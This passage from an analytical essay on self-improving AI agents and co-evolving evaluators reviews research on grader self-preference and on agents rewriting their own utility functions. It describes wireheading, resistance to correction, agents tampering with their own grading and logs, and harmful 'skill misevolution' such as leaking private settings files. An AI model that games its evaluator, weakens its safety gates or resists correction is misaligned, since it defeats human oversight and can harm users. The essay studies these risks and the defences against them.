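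Zeng and colleagues give another reason to distrust large gains. They examined the biggest improvements reported for self-improving agents on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a preference for one answer format. After they fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Nobody has audited the paper-writing agents this way, and having human reviewers judge the papers would be the obvious check.

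### Do AI reviewers favour AI papers?

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written papers in the test set but 64% to 86% of the AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues attribute this gap to self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own output.

Other research partly supports them. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 real conference papers, and capped the improvements they could report at the size of those in the human papers. GPT-5.5 gave the AI papers higher scores than the human ones, but human reviewers did not prefer them. GPT-5.5 therefore favoured machine-written text in general, not just its own.

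Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences. Reviewers who used AI rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favouritism disappeared once Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by AI hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones.

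Experiments outside peer review also disagree. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were judging, and that labelling work as the judge's own raised its score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias can persist without labels and was stronger when judges recognized their own output, especially in coding. The lenient reviewer in the Red Queen experiments may therefore favour machine-written text, or may be too easy on polished but weak papers.

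### Making the reviewer stricter

The remedy doesn't depend on the cause. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. In the next epoch, reviewers earn points for rejecting them. A reviewer $e$ then has the objective

$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_-(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_P(e)$$

where $p_+$ is the share of accepted conference papers that it also accepts, $p_-$ is the share of rejected ones that it also rejects, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects.

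Here are three reviewers with made-up figures:

| Reviewer | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $r_P$ | Accuracy on human papers | $Q_P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 80% | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Strict | 65% | 95% | 70% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The strict reviewer wins although it agrees with fewer conference decisions. Half the weight is on accepting good papers, so rejecting everything is a poor strategy. The objective now includes more than the anchor, so the $2\eta$ bound applies to $Q_P$ and no longer limits the loss of accuracy on human papers. The collection of AI papers also changes at each replacement, which adds another possible loss to the bound.

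In the real run, the stricter reviewer accepted 32% of the human test papers and 29% and 31% of the papers by the system's two writers. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline's reviewer. The test set had 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so these figures imply that the old reviewer accepted 38 good papers and 4 bad ones, while the new one accepted 31 good papers and 1 bad one. The new reviewer therefore rejected seven more good papers and three more bad ones than the old reviewer did.

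Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict on human and AI work. That holds for papers by their own two writers, but it accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers. Even equal acceptance rates show equal standards only if the papers are equally good, and no human checked that. If the AI papers were much weaker, accepting the same share of both would be too lenient on the AI work.

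### Proofs and their graders

In mathematics, each system wrote proofs for 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three AI graders marked the proofs out of 7. The hand-built prover is a pipeline that its designers used to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

| Prover | Average score | Average without the system's own grader | Full-credit proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
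| Hand-built | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, early prover | 3.73 | 3.63 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The early prover did no better than the baseline. The best evolved prover had the highest average score, but its lead over the hand-built prover disappeared without the grader that evolved alongside it. The hand-built prover also produced the most full-credit proofs. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is reliable.

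The system's own grader also seems to favor the prover it was paired with. It gave full credit to 12 of the best prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full credit to 8 and 9. All three gave the hand-built prover full credit for 11. The difference is only a few proofs, but it is what one would expect if the best prover had learned to score well with that particular grader.

The edits were sensible. The starting grader had four labels and no marking scheme. One edit added instructions to list the steps a proof needs, check whether the student had proved each one, and convert the result to points. A later edit added instructions to accept short proofs and proofs that differed from the reference solution, as human graders do. The prover improved when an edit switched off a step that rewrote every draft, because the rewriting had damaged sound proofs.

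The grader is a better result than the prover when judged against human marks. Iacob and colleagues report that its accuracy was 9% higher than that of earlier systems and that the search cost a third as much as the baseline's. In a smaller experiment with Nemotron 3 Ultra, they also removed parts of the method and tested the resulting graders on 548 proofs that people had marked. The grader from the full method gave exactly the same mark as the human on 67.3% of the proofs, compared with 58.8% without the collection of adversarial examples.

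Two other versions, which kept the same grader throughout the search, reached 56.0% and 65.7%. The full method beat the better of these by much less than the 9.7 points between them. Each figure is also uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment can't show that replacing the grader helped.

### What the anchor can and cannot measure

Each of these evaluators must perform well against a fixed set of trusted verdicts. People supplied the verdicts on papers and proofs, while test results determined which DeepSWE patches counted as correct. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that other systems with changing evaluators also keep an outside check, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

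Iacob and colleagues admit that the anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting but also limits them to what it can already measure. A reviewer that noticed a real flaw in a paper the conference had accepted would lose a point for rejecting it. An evaluator that began to value politeness would have no advantage if the delivery company's staff had ignored politeness when they marked old conversations.

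The Red Queen Gödel Machine suggests using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives on top of it, with the stricter reviewer as a first example. That reviewer's extra objective added a distinction that the conference decisions lacked, but people had to notice the leniency towards AI-written papers and write the objective that corrected it. The search could not have discovered the problem from the conference decisions alone, because all the papers in the anchor were by humans.

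## Dangers of letting the agent and its evaluator change together

A loop without an anchor like the Red Queen Gödel Machine's needs another standard for judging a new evaluation objective. The obvious candidates are the old objective and the new one. By 2016, research on idealized agents that can rewrite their own goals had shown that both choices can go wrong, in opposite ways.

### Which utility function judges the future?

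Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its present function or switch to any other. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which such an agent might value its options:

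- A **hedonistic** agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its edits would not change how it acts.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, and takes into account that an edited version of itself will act differently.

In symbols, the hedonistic and realistic agents value an action $a_t$ as

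$$Q^{he}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{he}\big], \qquad Q^{re}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{re,\,\pi_{t+1}}\big]$$

where $u_t$ is the present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ is the one the action selects, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later utility count for less, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the agent's way of choosing actions after the edit.

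Their example is an agent that plays chess for a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step, honest play is worth $0.6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 6$. The constant function is worth 10, so the hedonistic agent makes the switch. The realistic agent estimates how much chess reward its edited self would earn. That self would have no reason to play well, so it might earn 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, and the realistic agent keeps its original utility function. The ignorant agent values both options equally, so it might make the switch by accident.

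Everitt and colleagues prove that a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for every hedonistic agent, because no utility function can return more than 1. They also prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only harmless edits, meaning that each later version's actions are as good, judged by the original utility function, as those the first version would have chosen.

The second theorem assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do and that its edits don't affect its beliefs about the world. It also covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still interfere with the reward signal that the function takes as input. A realistic agent protects a flawed utility function just as firmly as a good one, so it will resist correction if its designers made a mistake. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it has reason to stop learning.

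### The same choice in a loop that edits its metric

A harness loop's rule for accepting a new metric can have the same effect, even though the loop doesn't plan ahead like these agents. In the earlier delivery company example, harness A scores 80 under the old metric and 60 under the one that also requires no repeat contact, while harness B scores 76 and 68. A useless third metric scores every conversation as a success. The table shows three ways of choosing between the metrics, with the winner in bold. The anchor figures are also made up.

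| Rule for comparing metrics | Old metric | No repeat contact | Always a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score it gives any harness | 80 | 68 | **100** |
| Old score of the harness it selects | **80** | 76 | 78 on average |
| Agreement with 50 marked conversations | 38 | **45** | 30 |

The top row's rule is hedonistic and picks the useless metric. The middle row's rule is realistic and never replaces the old metric, because no other metric can select better for the old score. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same limitation. Only the comparison with the anchor picks the better metric.

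A loop with an anchor is only as accurate as its anchor. The same weakness therefore remains one level up, and someone outside the loop has to correct the anchor's mistakes.

Ignorance also has a counterpart in harness loops. If a loop tests only how well an edited harness handles current requests, it won't detect damage the edit has done to the meta agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine guards against this by checking whether each new agent can still edit code.

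### Closed loops

Without an anchor, a loop could still try to improve by relying on its own output and its own judgement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse the extreme case, in which a model trains a successor only to imitate it. If $Q$ is the distribution of the model's output and $R$ that of its successor, the successor's expected loss is

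$$H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ doesn't depend on the successor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when $R = Q$, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Imitation alone therefore gives the loop no direction in which to improve.

Imperfect copying makes the problem worse by reducing diversity. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the last one, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ each generation. With 100 samples per generation, that chance falls on average to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations.

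Outside data can prevent this even if its share shrinks over time. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of outside data in round $t$. The fraction of the original error that remains is the product of the factors $(1 - \alpha_t)$. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains. The error shrinks to zero only if the shares add up to infinity. This corrects a stronger claim that the share must never fall below some minimum.

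These results don't apply well to most harness loops. The base model usually stays fixed, and Zenil and colleagues don't count a loop as closed if an independent test decides what succeeds. A chess program that learns only from its own games still has the rules to determine who won, and a coding harness has its test suite. Retrospective Harness Optimization comes closer to being closed, since the agent's own preferences select the harness, but the agent still runs real code and sees real errors. The results apply better to the part of Double Ratchet that relied on consensus among unlabelled outputs, where the metric did collapse without the anchor guards.

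Zenil and colleagues think it is harder to improve a system broadly when its evaluator must improve too. If one family of models both proposes and judges the changes, as in the Red Queen paper-writing experiment, a rising score may only mean that the models increasingly agree with one another. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies unreliable internal feedback as the main bottleneck in self-improvement and reports that repeated self-revision usually stops helping within a few rounds. Its source for the limit on self-revision dates from 2023, so current models may keep improving for longer.

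A more general limit is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

$$I(M; Y) \le I(M;\, D, B)$$

For the delivery company, $M$ could be what customers want, $D$ the logs and marked conversations, $B$ what the base model already knows, and $Y$ the evolved metric. The metric can't contain more information about what customers want than the data and the base model contain together. The model learned a great deal about customers in training, so the company isn't limited to what 50 marked conversations can teach. But if customers start to complain about something new, the loop can't detect it without new data.

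### How much a loop may change before its tests stop meaning anything

Even with a sound outside test, a self-improving loop can make its model too flexible for the data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that fits a curve to some points and may add another power of $x$ to its formula in each round. Adding a power never worsens the best fit to the existing points, so nothing in a loop that rewards only fit stops the additions. Eventually the formula can fit any set of points, including random ones, and a good fit gives no information about new points.

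Learning theorists measure the richness of a family of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn reliably from a limited sample, whatever the data look like, if and only if there is an upper limit on the VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because many families with limited VC dimensions can combine into one whose VC dimension has no limit.

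They propose two gates for each edit. One caps the VC dimension of everything within reach at $K$. The other requires the error rate on validation tasks to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin the designers choose and, up to a constant,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation tasks and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability that the validation results are misleading. If they aren't, every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. For example, if the error rate starts at 40%, the best reachable rate is 10% and $\tau$ is 2 points, the loop can accept at most 15 edits.

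The guarantee requires a lot of data. If $K$ is a modest 20, $\delta$ is 5%, and we ignore the constant, an edit tested on 50 validation tasks would have to lower the error rate by more than 100 points, so none could pass. With 10,000 tasks, it would still have to lower the rate by nearly 10 points. A harness is much richer than a $K$ of 20 implies. Even 100 lines of 40 characters can encode about $2^{32{,}000}$ different programs, which guarantees only that $K$ is at most 32,000. With $K$ at that limit, reducing $\varepsilon$ to 5 points would take about 13 million tasks. The theorem is a good argument for limiting the size of edits, as Xu and the designers of RRSI do, but they can't use it to choose the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern machine learning often does far better than such worst-case bounds predict.

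Their proof also assumes that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution and that the measure of error never changes. Co-evolution violates both assumptions because a new evaluator changes what counts as an error, and new agents give the evaluator new kinds of work to judge, such as the AI-written papers that were missing from the Red Queen anchor.

The gates also need protection, because an agent that can edit them may gain by weakening them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or adding another gate to control changes to them. That gate would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

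### Harm that the score does not record

A loop can also learn to do harm while its score correctly measures the work. Suppose some hurried customers of the delivery company persuade the support agent to skip the identity check. They are who they claim to be, so the refunds are correct and every conversation scores 1. The agent saves the shortcut as a skill. Months later, it uses the skill to skip the check for a stranger who is trying to get someone else's money.

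Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, call this "skill misevolution". In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside server, and to save it as the standard. The agent turns this into a skill. Much later, when asked for only the standard scripts, the agent sets up the same leak, although it would have handled that request safely without the skill.

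Shao and colleagues had already described such risks in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), one of several studies of how safety drifts as agents adapt. Mao and colleagues add a way to trace a single skill from the task that produced it to the later task where it does harm. They wrote 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks in each sequence alternate between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three related harmless ones, and the agent updates its skills after each group. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session. Only the skill library carries over from one task to the next, so any change in behaviour has to come from the skills.

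They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for learning skills, all with the same base model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved at least one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. Agents that saved no skills did almost no harm. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% of tasks to 1.5%, so the malicious tasks caused most of the harm.

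Learning also made the agents more useful, so the problem could go undetected in a loop that measures only completed work. Of the 15 combinations that did harm in the new session, 12 finished more of their legitimate work there than the same agents did without saved skills.

Unsafe skills can become established after only a few updates. In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, average harm in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is surprisingly high compared with the 1.5% average in the other control, so the size of the increase from zero to three tasks is uncertain. Skills from early malicious tasks had more time to spread. During learning, agents did harm on 40.7% of the harmless tasks if the malicious ones came first, and on 19.8% if they came last. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in the same update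 made little difference.

These percentages don't show how often misevolution happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for patterns that produce it and kept three that did so reliably, and nearly half the tasks in each sequence were malicious. The problem has also appeared outside this benchmark. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks on later, harmless tasks.

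### How well the remedy works

Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes them and when it uses them. A critic marks the unsafe passages in a new skill, and another component may delete or narrow those passages but never add text. When the agent looks for a skill, the system weighs each one's usefulness against its risk. The system also retires skills that keep appearing in harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks.

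The table shows results in the new session for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods. "Usefulness only" has the same controls as SafeEvolve but no information about safety. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for OpenClaw.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Finished the legitimate work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
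| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve is clearly best at keeping unsafe skills out of use. But each row covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve and SecureClaw differ in harm by only one task. SecureClaw's agents also finished far more of their work. The paper's summary emphasizes that SafeEvolve reduces usefulness by only 0.4 points during learning, but the loss in the new session is 12.7 points.

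Surprisingly, managing the skill library for usefulness only, without any safety information, prevented most of the harm and also produced the most useful agents. Perhaps many unsafe skills were simply poor skills. None of the protections did much to stop the malicious requests themselves, which succeeded 70.4% of the time without protection and 66.0% with SafeEvolve.

Archives can also preserve unsafe behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when a company tightens its safety rules, older agents keep the scores they earned under the looser ones, so the search may continue to branch from unsafe versions. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases scores after the evaluator changes, which would help provided the new safety rule is part of the evaluator.

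### Where the evaluator should sit

Shah and Kathrotia argue that an editable harness should never control its own grading, logs or permissions, and that no new version should have wider access than its parent. They want the grading code and logs kept in read-only storage outside the loop. They cite audits in which agents that could write to their own grading or logs tampered with them. Read-only storage blocks such tampering directly, whereas checks on an agent's saved memories mostly detect problems after they arise.

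Researchers who study co-evolution object that a fixed evaluator limits progress. Iacob and colleagues saw searches stall when the evaluator stayed the same, and they rely on the anchor to limit the damage from a bad replacement evaluator. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed but regard this as a limitation.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine already fixes the test software, the anchor's answers and, within each epoch, the evaluator, which is all compatible with read-only grading. The two sides disagree only about whether the program that writes the agents should also be allowed to write their next evaluator.

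There is some reason to worry about letting the agent and its evaluator change together, since the Red Queen proof grader seemed to favour the prover that had evolved alongside it. But a long search will find the flaws in a fixed evaluator. Where a reliable test already exists, as in much of programming, the gain from an evolving evaluator looks too small and uncertain to justify the extra risk. The case for an evolving evaluator is stronger in tasks such as report writing, where the alternative is a fixed rubric that may be just as flawed.

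If none of the delivery company's marked conversations involves a skipped identity check, the anchor can't reveal that an evaluator ignores such checks. A fixed evaluator with the same gap would also miss skipped checks, and the agents in *Practice Makes Unsafe* learned harmful skills without any control over their grading. Whether or not its evaluator changes, a loop therefore needs separate safety tests that it can't edit and that can block a version however well it scores.

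### Control and creativity

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman named the broader problem in the title of their 2020 conference paper on safe open-ended AI, *Tensions between Control and Creativity*. The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues makes this tension explicit, because under it a system is not open-ended for overseers who can foresee everything it will do.

However, designers can sometimes control an agent without predicting what it will do. A limit of 100 on refunds holds whatever method the support agent tries next. Such limits can also rule out good ideas, but a designer can limit what the agent is able to do without restricting how it does it. Limits work less well when the method itself is dangerous, as with an unsafe skill that uses only permitted tools.

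The *Hyperagents* experiments relied on containment of this kind. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They also logged every prompt, tool call and code change, and published the logs. They expect such safeguards to become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable, because agents may change faster than people can review them. That point still seems some way off for slower loops such as AIDE², which proposed only about 12 rewrites a day, few enough for one person to read.

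Zhang and colleagues argue for weighing the benefits of self-improving systems against the trust people are willing to place in them, rather than thinking about safety only in terms of absolute guarantees. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what evidence should earn an agent more trust and who should decide.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that anchors can be biased. An agent that learns to predict conference decisions reproduces the biases in those decisions and may amplify them. It could also make the biases easier to see, and they suggest that institutions might then change their standards. But some conference reviewers already use AI. If AI reviews influence the decisions that go into the next anchor, the anchor will partly reflect the judgement of the models it is supposed to check.
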